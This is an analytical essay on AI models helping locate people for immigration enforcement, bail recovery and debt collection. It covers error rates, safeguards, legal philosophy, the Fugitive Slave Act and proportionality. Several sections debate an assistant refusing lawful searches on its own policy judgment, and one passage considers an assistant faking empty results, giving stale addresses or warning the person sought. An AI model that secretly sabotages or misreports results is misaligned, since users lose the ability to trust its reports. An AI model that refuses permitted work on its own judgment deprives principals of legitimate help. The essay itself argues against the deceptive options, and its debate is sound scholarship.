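These complaints are unproven. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Private Education Loan Ombudsman receives record number of complaints* (2026), the CFPB said in a report on student loans that it checks whether a complainant has a relationship with the company but not whether the allegations are accurate. Some people who say they owe nothing are wrong or lying. But many people who get a letter meant for somebody else probably throw it away without complaining.

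The category also combines mistakes with different causes. A man may say he doesn't owe a debt because the collector called him about a credit card belonging to someone with the same name, or because he paid the bill last month. A better address search might help in the first case but not in the second.

More recent figures are less useful for this question. FOX6's *Debt collection calls spiked in 2025* reports that more than 400,000 Americans complained to the Federal Trade Commission about debt collection in 2025, and that about half described the calls as harassing, fraudulent or threatening. Harassing calls can reach the right person, and some of the fraudulent callers were probably not collectors.

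In request C, the debtor's namesake may ignore the letters because he knows he doesn't owe anything. If the collector sues, the namesake may ignore the lawsuit too, or never receive the papers. The collector can then win by default, and the namesake may not take the matter seriously until money is taken from his wages.

For bail recovery, the evidence consists mostly of individual cases, such as that of a woman in Texas whom a bounty hunter beat after mistaking her for someone else, so there is no good basis for estimating an error rate. But each error may be more dangerous than in debt collection, because the agent often arrives in person and expects resistance. He also loses his legal basis for acting, because nobody in a stranger's house agreed to the bail contract. People who hear armed men forcing the door at night may reasonably think they are being robbed, and shoot.

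### Who pays for a mistake

When a search leads to the wrong person, that person can lose far more than the afternoon the enforcer usually loses. Nick spent only one night in jail, but the case cost his family $45,000 in lost wages and legal fees, and a court ordered him to live apart from his children, one of whom was seven months old. Dillon pledged the title to his truck to post bond. Lipps found after her release that she had lost her home, her car and her belongings.

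Responsibility is also easy to spread around. Fargo's police chief pointed out that prosecutors had applied for the warrant to arrest Lipps and a judge had agreed to it, according to FindLaw. She spent part of her time in jail because she fought extradition. An immigration search can involve even more parties: a data broker, an AI company, a contractor, a subcontractor who photographs the house, and the officers who make the arrest. Each may assume that someone else will catch an error.

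Paying contractors for speed can make this worse. The American Immigration Council reports that ICE's contractors can earn bonuses for confirming a location within seven or 14 days. A hypothetical contractor might get 5 percent of addresses wrong. One more check would catch every error, but it would cost $20 and the delay would lose the contractor a $50 bonus. If mistakes carry no penalty, each check leaves the contractor $70 worse off. Only one check in 20 would find an error, so ICE would have to charge more than $1,400 for each wrong address to make checking worthwhile for the contractor.

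These figures are invented, and the accuracy bonus that ICE planned to offer could have the same effect as a penalty. A contractor may also want to keep ICE's business, but it will care mainly about the errors that ICE notices and complains about. A family that was frightened one morning and then left alone may never appear in ICE's records.

Bail recovery agents have a similar incentive because they are paid only if they return the defendant. Debt collectors depend less on speed, but sending a letter to the wrong person costs them little more than postage.

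### Could better matching reduce mistakes?

The main argument for using AI here is that the alternatives also make mistakes. Without it, a tired investigator may be working from a common name and an old address, or agents may sweep a neighborhood without looking for anyone in particular. Agency officials say Mobile Fortify has led to fewer detentions of people with legal status, according to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*.

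In at least one case, a facial recognition app corrected an error that agents had already made. IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech* reports that agents in Chicago detained a citizen named Gutiérrez, who had no identification with him. They then scanned his face, and the result showed that he was telling the truth.

Mistaken stops also depend on how agents choose their targets. Scott Shuchart, a former senior immigration official, told ProPublica that deportation agents used to rely on intelligence to find specific individuals, but are now sent into communities or workplaces where undocumented immigrants might be. If accurate skip tracing replaced some of those sweeps, agents would probably stop fewer citizens. But ICE could just as well add skip tracing without cutting back on sweeps.

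A language model could also catch errors that people miss. ICE officials thought a later officer might overlook evidence of citizenship in several pages of comments. Models are good at finding such evidence, as well as receipts showing that a debtor has paid or court notices with a new date. An assistant that looked for reasons not to act on a file might prevent more wrongful arrests than one that only looked for addresses.

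ICE or its contractors could test whether AI reduces mistakes overall. They could take a random sample of cases, have investigators trace half with AI and half without, and then send someone who doesn't know which method produced each address to find out who lives there. If the true error rates were 5 percent without AI and 3 percent with it, about 1,500 cases in each half would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Both halves together would be about 6 percent of one monthly batch of 50,000.

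The test would have to use the actual task. Biometric Update's *Biometrics benchmarks and national ID rollouts show where investment matters* reports that, in recent results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, developers that do well at one kind of face matching can do much worse at another. Likewise, a program that finds homeowners in Ohio may do badly with recent immigrants who rent rooms and have no credit history. The results should also separate searches that found nothing from searches that found the wrong person, because a program could look more successful just by rarely reporting that it found no one.

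Better accuracy might not mean fewer mistakes if AI also increases the number of searches. Suppose investigators trace 10,000 people by hand and get 5 percent wrong, which is 500 errors. If AI cuts the error rate to 2 percent but makes tracing cheap enough that they trace 50,000 people, they will make 1,000 errors. Although a smaller share of searches would go wrong, more people would be living at an address wrongly linked to the person being sought.

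### Safeguards

Each mistake needs its own check:

| Mistake | Why it is easy to miss | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared name | The name matches exactly | A full birth date and at least one more identifier, such as a former address |
| Stale address | The record was once correct | The date of every source, and a recent source that did not copy an older one |
| Merged records | The birth date matches too | The original records, especially any that put one person in two places at once |
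| Right person, wrong claim | The identity is correct | A fresh look at the order, court file or balance just before acting |
| Invented or wrongly joined facts | The summary reads smoothly | A source for each fact, and a clear label on each inference |

An assistant can do some of this. In request A, it could say that a lease from March 2024 matches the man's name and birth date, that it found nothing more recent, and that another man with the same name lives nearby. This answer is less satisfying than a single address, but much more useful to an officer who wants to avoid going to the wrong home.

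A numerical score can also convey uncertainty, if someone has tested it. A Palantir app gives ICE a confidence score out of 100 for each home address, according to YAC News' *ICE pays bounties to find immigrants as AI tools misidentify people* (2026). If the score is meant as a probability, about 80 of every 100 addresses with a score of 80 should be right. Unless someone has checked this, an officer can't tell whether an address with a score of 80 is probably right or barely better than a guess. The same applies when an assistant says it is "fairly confident".

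Human confirmation helps only if the reviewer has new evidence and enough time to consider it. According to Yu and Wessler, a legal settlement now bars Detroit police from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup, and Indiana has a similar law. These rules are sensible because they require evidence the software did not influence. An equivalent rule for skip tracing would require evidence beyond the database result, such as a recent document from a separate source that places the person at the address.

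Review rules also help only if people follow them. New York's police require a second examiner and a supervisor to review possible face matches before investigators receive them. Yet records for about a third of the searches by the department's Intelligence Division in 2024 and 2025 showed no supervisory review, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*. The city's watchdog acknowledged that the written requirements were ambiguous. A small contractor with thousands of names a month would probably find it even harder to review matches consistently.

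The time-stamped photographs that ICE wants from its contractors are weaker confirmation than they may appear. A picture of a house shows that somebody went there, but it doesn't show that the person sought lives there unless it includes that person, or at least their name on the mailbox.

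## Is it enough that the search is lawful?

Even an accurate search can be controversial. Suppose the man in request A does have a final removal order, and the assistant has found his current address. Someone who thinks he should be allowed to stay will still object to helping ICE arrest him. An obvious reply is that the search is legal, so the assistant should defer to ICE's legal authority and require nothing more.

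### The argument for deference

The case for deference has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Citizens disagree, mostly in good faith, about what justice requires.
2. They still have to act together, so they need a procedure for settling what to do.
3. Legislatures and courts provide that procedure. An assistant that serves millions of people has no mandate to overrule the result.
4. An assistant also knows less about a case than the court or agency that decided it.
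5. Therefore, if the law allows a search, the assistant should help with it.

The first three premises draw on the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's work on whether judges should be able to strike down laws passed by an elected legislature. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) assumes that people who take rights seriously will still disagree about them, because the questions are hard, but that they need "a basis for common action". He rejects the suggestion that a legislature's decision should stand unless it violates rights, because people disagree about exactly that: whether the law violates rights. A rule that assistants should help with a lawful search unless the search is unjust has the same weakness.

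Waldron also thinks it matters who decides, regardless of who would decide best. A parent has the right to decide whether to discipline her child, even if a passer-by would choose more wisely. Similarly, an AI model might reason about immigration better than Congress does and still lack the right to decide. Waldron was writing about courts, but his argument seems, if anything, stronger when extended to software. Judges hold public office and publish their reasons, whereas an assistant can apply its maker's opinions in millions of private conversations.

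An argument by another legal philosopher, Joseph Raz, supports the fourth premise. In *The Obligation to Obey*, Raz (1985) imagines someone whose tools could injure passersby. Government experts, whose judgment is much more reliable than his, have written safety rules for these tools, so he ought to follow the rules. An immigration judge's order may deserve similar respect from an assistant, because the judge had a file and perhaps a hearing, while the assistant has one sentence from a contractor's employee.

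But Raz is hard to cite in support of deference, because he denies that people have a general duty to obey the law, even in a reasonably just state. He thinks the law's authority varies with the person and the subject. For example, drug safety rules bind someone who knows less than the experts, but the world's leading expert on pharmaceuticals has no such reason to defer to the government about them. Raz also warns of "risks, moral and other, in uncritical acceptance of authority".

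On Raz's account, an assistant should defer on some questions but not others. The judge in request A decided whether the man may stay in the country, not whether a lease signed in 2024 belongs to him or to someone with the same name. An assistant that has just compared the records may have better evidence about the lease than anyone else involved, and ICE's legal authority is no reason to leave out doubts about the match.

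Critics think Raz's approach misses what is special about democracy. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the approach cannot convincingly explain where democratic authority comes from. If that is right, the case for deference has to rest mainly on Waldron's argument, which doesn't require the law to be wise.

### Permission to search and a duty to help

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true. Waldron's passer-by isn't allowed to overrule the parent, but he doesn't have to hold the child still for her. Similarly, a law that allows a collector to look for a debtor means that strangers can't stop him just because they dislike debt collection, but it doesn't require them to help him.

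A court that strikes down a law ends its effect for everyone, but an assistant that declines request C leaves the collector with all his legal powers. He can still use a database or hire an investigator. Even a person who accepts a strict duty to obey the law could decline the request, because no law orders the assistant to help.

Someone who thinks assistants should defer to the law can answer that scale matters, because if every capable assistant refused the same kind of search, the companies behind them would have something close to a veto. How close depends on whether enforcers have other ways to find people. For now they have plenty, so a refusal mostly makes a search slower or more expensive. The objection would be much more serious if enforcers came to depend on a single company's model.

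Waldron's argument also depends on democratic institutions working reasonably well and on most people caring about the rights of minorities. Waldron accepts that it fails for "discrete and insular" minorities, groups who face prejudice and share too few interests with others to build political coalitions. The man in request A cannot vote for the Congress that writes immigration law, whereas the debtor in request C can vote for Congress if he is a citizen.

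That alone probably doesn't make noncitizens an exception. Every country applies its immigration law to people who can't vote there, and immigrants in the United States have relatives, employers and many sympathetic voters on their side. Even if Congress treats noncitizens unfairly, Waldron would also ask whether a software company would treat them any better.

The argument gives less support to decisions ICE makes on its own. Waldron defends laws that a legislature has debated and passed, and he assumes courts will check whether officials follow them. The 2025 memo on entering homes, for example, was only ICE's reading of its own powers. An assistant that defers to Congress on who may stay in the country doesn't have to accept every claim ICE makes about how it may arrest people.

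### When searching becomes cheap

Laws about searching may also depend on an unstated assumption about what searches cost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collection firm recovers an average of 20 percent of the debt owed by the people it finds and keeps 30 percent of what it recovers, so it earns six cents per dollar of debt. If finding someone costs $60, the firm loses money looking for anyone who owes less than $1,000. If an AI agent can do it for $1, the threshold falls to about $17. A legislature that allowed collectors to look for debtors may never have considered whether they should look for people who owe $20, because the expense already prevented it.

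The Supreme Court took this kind of change seriously in *Carpenter*, its decision on cell phone location records, noting that the records made tracking someone cheap and easy compared with older methods.

Raz wrote in 1985 that governments increasingly pursue their aims by spending money instead of giving orders, and that the controls on government power were designed mainly for orders. ICE's skip tracing program is a good example, because the agency can buy searches from contractors without a new law.

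But an old law isn't necessarily outdated. Officials revisit these rules, as the CFPB did before it withdrew its credit header proposal. If they consider a new technology and leave the rules alone, that is also a decision, even if a bad one. The argument from cost is also a much stronger reason to hesitate over a batch of 50,000 names than over a single search, which a human investigator could always have done.

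### The Fugitive Slave Act

The best-known example of a lawful search for an unjust purpose is the hunt for people who had escaped slavery. The US Constitution required their return, and in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842) the Supreme Court struck down state laws that interfered with it. Edward Prigg, the agent of a Maryland slaveholder, had seized Margaret Morgan and her children in Pennsylvania and taken them south after a local official refused to hear the case.

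After the decision, Northern states could no longer protect a fugitive, but nobody in them had to help the person claiming him, as the essayist Lewis Hyde explains in *ICE and Our Immigrants* (2026), which compares abolitionists with today's opponents of ICE. In October 1842, a Boston constable arrested George Latimer for a Virginian named James Gray. Under public pressure, the sheriff ordered the jailer to let Latimer go. Gray would have had to take him back without local help, in a city where crowds were ready to rescue him. He gave up his claim for $400. Massachusetts then banned its officials from helping in such cases.

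Congress responded in 1850 with the *Fugitive Slave Act*, which made help compulsory. It allowed officials to summon bystanders and commanded "all good citizens" to assist. Another section, reproduced in House Divided's *1850 Fugitive Slave Act*, set penalties for knowingly obstructing an arrest or attempting a rescue. The accused had no right to a jury or to challenge their detention through habeas corpus, according to Washington Monthly's *Trump’s Deportation Frenzy Echoes the Fugitive Slave Hunts of the 1850s* (2025). The commissioners who decided these cases received $10 for sending someone south and $5 for ruling in the person's favor.

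Writers who invoke the Act today are often predicting a political backlash. They may well be right, but a backlash doesn't prove that a policy is unjust. The journalist Jelani Cobb argues that the Act made slavery personal for Northerners who saw their neighbors at risk, and he sees a similar reaction to videos of ICE arrests. Mihm (2026), in *ICE Enforcement Is Echoing the Fugitive Slave Act*, warns that unpopular deportations could provoke similar resistance.

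The Act is a counterexample to the rule that an assistant should help with any lawful search, because that rule would have required it to find Margaret Morgan. Waldron can avoid this result because a country that enslaved people and gave them no vote did not meet his conditions, but a rule that checks only whether the search is legal cannot. The philosopher David Estlund adds that, as Waldron recognizes, only some disagreements can count against a claim to authority.

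The comparison with current immigration enforcement fails in several ways. The Act sent people back to be someone's property, usually for life, and their children could inherit that status. Deportation can separate families and sometimes sends people into danger, but it doesn't make anyone property. Someone can consistently believe that countries may control their borders and that nobody may own another person. Immigrants can also ask a federal court to release them, as Garrison Gibson did in Minnesota. ICE's contractors may earn bonuses for confirming addresses, but unlike the commissioners of 1850, they don't decide whether anyone has to leave.

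The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required citizens to help capture people who had escaped slavery if a commissioner summoned them. Current law doesn't require ordinary citizens to help ICE find people, so an AI company that declines to trace someone for ICE normally isn't breaking the law.

Refusing to cooperate can also be wrong. Southern states withheld cooperation from federal desegregation orders, and Prince Edward County in Virginia closed its public schools for five years to avoid integrating them. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice's *Federalism and State Responses to ICE* (2026) uses this history to examine today's state laws. It concludes that most state lawmakers now accept that immigration agents should exist and object mainly to their methods. They also differ in this from the abolitionists, who rejected the purpose of the laws they resisted.

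Prigg's work was closer in form to request B than to request A, because he was a private agent who crossed a state line to recapture someone for a client. There is a very large difference between the cases, since the woman in request B agreed to return to court in exchange for her release. But the fact that a power to seize people is old and well established is weak evidence that using it is right.

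The Act therefore supports a minimum standard. Even when a search is lawful, an assistant shouldn't help find people so that someone can enslave them or persecute them for their religion. Most people would say request A easily meets that standard. Some critics of the deportation campaign would disagree, but the standard would cause disagreement about far fewer searches than a rule requiring the assistant to approve of every purpose.

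### Declining, obstructing and warning

An assistant that won't help with request A could respond in very different ways. It could tell the contractor's employee that it won't search for the man. It could pretend to search and report that it found nothing, or deliberately give her an old address. If it can send messages, it could warn the man that ICE is looking for him.

Only the first response is a plain refusal. A private company generally has no duty to help with a search unless a court order or a specific law requires it. But federal law makes it a crime to conceal, harbor or shield from detection someone known to be in the country unlawfully. Whether a false address or a private warning would count could depend on the details, including what each person intended. An open refusal is much safer legally because it hides nothing from ICE.

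The moral difference is similar. Raz imagines an opponent of nuclear power who considers blocking the roads to a construction site. He thinks that even if the policy is wrong, an illegal blockade could encourage others to coerce the government and weaken its ability to do good. Declining to sell the builders cement would not have that effect. Secretly giving a contractor bad results is more like the blockade, and it also means lying to a user who may be relying on the answer. If assistants did this even occasionally, nobody, including a family looking for a missing relative, could trust an assistant that said it had found nothing.

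Warning the person sought is harder to condemn in every case, because many people admire those who warned fugitives in the 1850s. But an assistant has heard only one side and usually can't check it, so it could just as easily tip off a violent man before an arrest. It would also be using information that the enforcer gave it for another purpose. An assistant can still answer general questions. If the person sought asks what officers may do with an administrative warrant, explaining the law isn't a warning, as long as the answer uses nothing from the contractor's request.

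The line between declining to help and obstructing has received the most attention in disputes over "sanctuary" laws, which limit how far state and local officials cooperate with ICE. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 1997 that the federal government "may not compel the States" to carry out its regulatory programs, as Hyde recounts. Several trial judges have relied on this principle to dismiss federal lawsuits against sanctuary laws. A Colorado judge did so in March 2026, following similar rulings in Illinois and New York, according to Colorado Politics' *Federal judge dismisses U.S. government lawsuit against Colorado, Denver’s ‘sanctuary’ laws* (2026). In October, Judge Ramon Reyes dismissed a case against New York City because he saw no real difference between ordering the city to take part and forbidding it to keep its staff out, as Fredly (2026) reports in *NYC Sanctuary Laws Survive As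 Judge Rules Feds Can’t Force City*.

States have had less success controlling what federal agents do. Courts have blocked a California law banning masks for federal officers and another requiring them to show identification. A state may keep its own employees out of an operation, but it generally can't regulate the federal officers who carry it out.

In its appeal of the Colorado case, the administration argues that sanctuary policies actively obstruct enforcement (Setty, *Feds Seek Circuit Court Reversals In Sanctuary Policy Battle*, 2026). Colorado replies that Congress made helping with immigration enforcement voluntary (Lotshaw, *Colorado Says Sanctuary Law Appeal Hinges On Distortions*, 2026). The outcome is uncertain. At an October hearing on the Illinois laws, appeals judges pressed the government to explain how refusing to help was unlawful interference, but they also doubted that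 the cooperation it wanted would amount to unconstitutional compulsion (Bott, *7th Circ. Probes Trump's Challenge Of Ill. Sanctuary Laws*, 2026).

Declining a request can cause harm even when it is legal. The Department of Homeland Security says that New York City failed to honor 14,916 ICE detainers between January 2025 and September 2026. It links the people named in them to 47,750 criminal charges and convictions, some for homicide and sexual assault. That total combines accusations with proven crimes, and we can't tell from it how many of these people ICE arrested anyway or how many committed another crime after their release. Still, the city's policy probably let some dangerous people go free who would otherwise have been in ICE custody, and anyone who defends refusal has to accept that possibility.

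The rule against compelling states doesn't protect AI companies, because it concerns the powers of state governments. A company's freedom to decline is less secure because it depends mostly on no law ordering the company to help, and Congress could try to pass one. The government can also use its existing powers. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the defense secretary threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct some private production, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

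### Is refusing a political choice?

An AI company that refused immigration searches but helped debt collectors could be accused of taking sides. Trump administration officials have made a similar complaint about Anthropic's military restrictions. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said he couldn't trust Anthropic's models because the company was too "wedded to their own policy preferences", according to Mint's *US drafts strict guidelines for AI companies after Pentagon's clash with Anthropic*.

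As a remedy, the administration has proposed contracts that require AI companies to defer to the government. In March 2026, draft rules for civilian agencies would have required the companies to grant an irrevocable license for "any lawful" use of their systems, according to The Telegraph India's *US government drafts strict AI contract rules amid Pentagon-Anthropic dispute*. The rules would also have barred contractors from building partisan or ideological judgments into their systems' output.

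However, helping with every lawful search favors whoever has the legal authority and money to search, and the person sought usually has neither. If an administration doubles the number of people it wants to deport, a company that does this doubles its contribution too. People who defend deferring to the law can reply that the company is only respecting a procedure that both sides accept, and that the other side can win the next election. That is a good reason not to sabotage the policy but a weaker reason to work on it, since nothing decided through that procedure requires private companies to help.

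No policy can affect everyone equally, but a company can still choose rules for reasons that don't depend on which side benefits. Waldron similarly argues that we shouldn't choose a political procedure because it is likely to produce the result we want on abortion, since the losing side would have no reason to accept the procedure. A rule against "helping with deportations" would fail this test, while a rule against tracking people without their consent, or against running thousands of searches that nobody reviews, is more likely to pass.

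One way to check is to change the politics of the request and keep everything else the same. Suppose a state agency asked for the same kind of search, with the same level of review, to locate 50,000 gun owners who had ignored an order to surrender their weapons. A company that would help with this request or request A, but not both, should be able to point to a difference other than its opinion of guns and immigration. For example, the gun owners might pose a more immediate danger, or face a fine instead of detention. If the company can't find a difference, the officials' complaint is fair.

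The same check applies to debt collection. An assistant could reasonably give the collector in request C more help than the contractor in request A because a letter does less harm than an arrest. That reason depends on what happens to the person found, so by the same reasoning the assistant should give less help to a collector who wants the address to have the debtor jailed.

Some people would defend an assistant's refusal as a matter of conscience. A doctor who objects to abortion can often decline to perform one, provided that someone else can treat the patient. Critics of such exemptions argue that professionals who choose a job with special privileges shouldn't let private convictions determine which lawful services people get. This criticism is weaker for request A because the contractor can use another tool and nobody's health depends on it. But it is stronger in that every copy of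 a model may refuse at once, whereas a colleague can step in for a doctor who refuses.

It is also unclear whose conscience is at stake, since nobody knows whether an AI model has one. The people who built it may not want their work used to find immigrants for arrest, but customers can't question objections they haven't been told about. A public rule is easier to defend than a model's judgment of immigration policy in the middle of a conversation, because people can criticize the rule, compare it with how the company treats other customers, and decide whether to buy the product.

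Two court decisions on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons give some idea of what a company risks by refusing. In August 2026, a federal judge in California found that labeling the company a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it couldn't punish Anthropic by telling military contractors to cut unrelated ties with the company, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

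In September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain under a different law. The majority accepted that software with built-in restrictions might fail to do a lawful task when the military needed it, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a critical account of Anthropic's position. The stakes are lower in skip tracing, but reliability is a reasonable concern there too. A contractor who learns before signing that an assistant won't trace people can choose another product, but one who finds out halfway through a batch of 50,000 names has a legitimate complaint, even if the refusal was right.

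## How should the purpose of a search be weighed against harm to the person found?

A lawful search can still do more harm than its purpose justifies. Courts in many countries check for this with a proportionality test, which requires an intrusion to serve a legitimate aim, help achieve it, go no further than necessary, and not cause harm that outweighs the aim's benefits. An assistant can use this test without deciding what immigration or debt law should be.

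### The four steps

The idea that a measure should fit its cause is old. Lord Reed (2026), president of the UK Supreme Court, points out in *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality* that Magna Carta tied fines to the degree of the offense. The modern proportionality test comes from German administrative law, and the European Court of Human Rights and the EU's top court later adopted it. Canada's Supreme Court gave it more structure in 1986. Reed adapted the Canadian version in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), which concerned whether the British government could shut an Iranian bank out of London's financial markets. American courts make little use of the test, according to Columbia Law School's *Justice Barak, Former President of Israeli Supreme Court, Addresses Human Rights*.

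In Reed's version, a court considers four things:

1. **Aim:** whether the objective is important enough to justify limiting a right.
2. **Connection:** whether the measure is rationally connected to that objective.
3. **Necessity:** whether a less intrusive measure would have worked without unacceptably compromising the objective.
4. **Balance:** whether the harm to the people affected outweighs the objective, counting only as much of the objective as the measure will achieve.

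A measure can pass the other steps and still fail the last, the balance step. Suppose ICE searched every home in a city for people with removal orders. The aim would be legitimate, the searches would find people, and perhaps nothing milder would find as many. The obvious objection is the harm to everyone else in the city, which counts fully only in the balance step.

Judges who agree on the steps of a proportionality test can still disagree about the answer. The whole court approved Reed's formulation of the test in *Bank Mellat*, but the majority and the minority applied it very differently, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013). The post calls the principle "a potentially unruly horse laden with value judgments".

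### What an assistant would weigh

Two features of the legal proportionality test also apply to an assistant's decision. Courts consider proportionality only after they have found that a measure is lawful, so if a debt collector plans to lie to the debtor's sister, which is unlawful, the assistant doesn't need to weigh the purpose of the search against the harm. Courts also give weight to the responsible authority's own judgment of that balance, depending on how well placed it was to judge. An assistant should therefore give a good deal of weight to Congress's view that ICE should carry out removal orders, but very little to a contractor's guess about one man's family.

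The main change is that the assistant is judging its own help, not the whole deportation program or the whole bail system. It needs five inputs:

- **The enforcement interest** is what the enforcer would achieve by finding this person, such as a removal, a court appearance or $1,800.
- **The harm** covers both what will probably happen to the person sought and their family and the worst that realistically could. The worst case deserves separate attention when nobody could undo it.
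- **The chance of error** is the chance that the assistant points to the wrong person or home.
- **The added help** is how much more likely the enforcer is to find the person with the assistant than without it.
- **The less intrusive route** is any way to achieve the aim without giving the enforcer a location, such as a letter that the post office forwards or papers that a court arranges to deliver.

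A simple formula shows how four of these fit together. Let *a* be the added chance that the enforcer acts on an address because the assistant helped, and *p* the chance that the address is right. Let *V* be the value of enforcing the claim, *H* the harm to the person sought and their family, and *W* the harm to strangers if the address is wrong. The expected net benefit of helping is:

*a* × [*p*(*V* − *H*) − (1 − *p*)*W*]

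When finding the right person would do only slightly more good than harm, even a fairly small error rate can make a search do more harm than good overall. Suppose, with invented units, that finding the right person does 10 units more good than harm, and that sending officers to the wrong family does 100 units of harm. The search then has to be right about 91 percent of the time to break even. If finding the right person does only 5 units more good than harm, the required accuracy rises above 95 percent.

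A common defense of helping is that the enforcer would find the person anyway. If that is true, *a* in the formula is small, but *a* multiplies the benefit as well as the harm. So if a search does more harm than good, a small *a* reduces the net harm but doesn't turn it into a benefit. The size of *a* matters mostly when the search is weighed against harms that don't depend on *a*, such as turning away an honest customer.

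### What happens to people who are found

Most of the evidence on deportation concerns families. In a study of six places where immigration officers had carried out operations, family income fell by an average of 70 percent in the six months after a parent's arrest, and nearly a quarter of families reported that parents went hungry, according to the Migration Policy Institute. Its review with the Urban Institute also found that the effects on children resemble those of a parent's imprisonment, including trauma, unstable housing and, among boys, aggression. The six-site study covers families affected by particular operations, so the 70 percent figure can't be generalized to everyone ICE arrests, though losing a main earner would do similar damage almost anywhere.

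Researchers at the Brookings Institution estimate that about 205,000 children, most of them US citizens, have lost a parent to detention since January 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Immigration Arrests Are Fuelling a Mental Health Crisis for Hundreds of Thousands*. Federal officials deny that they are separating families. Part of the dispute is over who is responsible, since a deported parent can sometimes take a child along, but the child then loses a home and a school instead.

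Some of the harm also reaches people ICE never looks for. According to the Migration Policy Institute's *The Health Costs to Children of Stepped-Up U.S. Immigration Enforcement*, research from earlier periods of heavy enforcement found that fear of arrest has lasting effects on physical and mental health, whatever the actual level of enforcement. A single search adds almost nothing to that fear, but a program that searches for 1.5 million people probably adds a lot.

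The causal evidence is better for jail before trial, because courts often assign bail judges more or less at random. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, by Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang (2018), uses this to compare similar defendants in Philadelphia and Miami who were assigned lenient or strict judges. Release made defendants about 14 percentage points less likely to be convicted, mainly because fewer of them pleaded guilty, and about 9 points more likely to have a formal job three to four years later. It also made them about 16 points more likely to miss court. Detention had no net effect on future crime.

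These results cover the first decision to release or detain someone, so they don't directly measure what happens after a bounty hunter brings a defendant back. Judges may well be harsher on someone who has already missed court. Still, the pressure to plead guilty in order to go home should be much the same.

The most measurable consequence of losing a debt lawsuit is that the creditor can take part of the debtor's pay. Anthony DeFusco, Brandon Enriquez and Maggie Yellen (2024) used records from a large payroll company in *Wage Garnishment in the United States* and found that more than one worker in 100 was losing wages to delinquent debt in 2019. The typical spell lasted about five months and took about 11 percent of gross earnings. At that rate, a man who earns $3,000 a month would pay off the $1,800 in request C in five to six months, before interest and court costs. He could miss a rent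 payment as a result, and the start of garnishment was also associated with more people leaving their jobs. This is still a much smaller loss than detention or deportation, and the man may owe the money.

### How much is immigration enforcement worth?

People disagree more about the value of deportation than about the value of collecting a debt or getting a defendant to court. The political philosophers David Miller and Joseph Carens have set out much of the disagreement.

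In *Controlling Immigration in the Name of Self-Determination*, Miller argues that a people can govern itself only if it has some control over who belongs to it. People who settle permanently should eventually become citizens, so immigration policy shapes the future electorate. New citizens make new demands on public policy, and even a small group can change the result of a close vote. Current citizens therefore have a reason to decide how many people come and who they are.

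One objection is that immigration rules greatly affect people who had no vote on them. Miller replies that a rejected applicant to Oxford may suffer a real setback, but nobody thinks this entitles him to help set the admissions policy.

Miller treats deportation differently from refusing entry. He argues that all permanent residents, including noncitizens, have a right not to be expelled because they have relationships and projects in the place where they've settled. He makes this argument mainly to explain why a state can't deport its own citizens, and he doesn't work out how it applies to someone who settled without permission. The man in request A might have the interests Miller describes, but Miller also thinks a strong interest doesn't by itself create a right.

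The argument about the future electorate also applies rather weakly to request A. A man with a removal order usually has no path to citizenship, so letting him stay won't change who votes. The better argument for finding him is that rules about entry mean little if nobody enforces them. This supports enforcing removal orders in general, but it is hard to say how strongly it supports finding one particular man.

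Carens accepts for most of his argument that states may control immigration. In BBVA OpenMind's *Immigration and Citizenship*, he writes that states may deport any irregular migrants (people who settled without authorization) they catch. But he thinks these migrants' claim to stay grows stronger every year as they form attachments, until how they arrived no longer matters. He has suggested a legal right to stay after a fixed period, such as five to seven years, according to Opinio Juris' *Amnesty for Undocumented Immigrants* (2009). He also separates who has the authority to decide a policy from whether the policy is right. On that view, an assistant can accept that Congress makes immigration law and still give weight to the law's effect on a particular family.

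Toward the end, Carens questions border control itself. He writes that "Borders have guards and the guards have guns," and that most of the people they keep out are ordinary and peaceful. Anyone who accepts this more radical argument would give very little weight to ICE's interest in most removals.

Critics dispute the idea that time creates a right to stay. Peter Schuck, a legal scholar, replied in Boston Review that the prospect of amnesty would encourage more people to come, and that fraud gets harder to detect as evidence ages. A contributor to Crooked Timber's *The Ethics of Immigration symposium* raises the case of Katherine Ann Power, who lived as a fugitive for 23 years after a violent bank robbery. She built a family and a career, but went to prison after turning herself in. The contributor argues that if 23 years did not cancel the state's claim on her, time alone can't create a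 right to stay.

The Power case shows that the passage of time must be weighed against the seriousness of what someone did. Time may still matter when the only offense was living somewhere without permission, and the same critic thinks there are good moral reasons to offer amnesty to people who fled poverty or oppression. Length of residence therefore seems relevant to request A, though no particular number of years is decisive.

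How much weight enforcement deserves also depends on which purpose it serves. The White House often defends deportation as a way to help American workers. But a National Bureau of Economic Research study found that mass deportation has cost Americans jobs, according to *Mass deportations are killing jobs for Americans*, an article in the left-leaning outlet Raw Story. If the study is right, the economic argument fails at the connection step. Miller's argument is unaffected because it doesn't depend on wages or jobs.

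Judges disagree about how much evidence to require that a measure serves its aim. In *Shvidler*, a 2025 British sanctions case, most of the Supreme Court thought that a vital national aim could justify a measure that advanced it less directly. Lord Leggatt dissented and dismissed the government's reasoning as "armchair theories", according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court decides on the correct standard of review for proportionality*.

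### Request A: the man with a removal order

Carrying out a final removal order is a legitimate aim, even on the view that Carens adopts for most of his argument. The connection usually holds too, because ICE can't arrest a man it can't find. (If his home country refuses to take him back, though, finding him may lead only to detention.)

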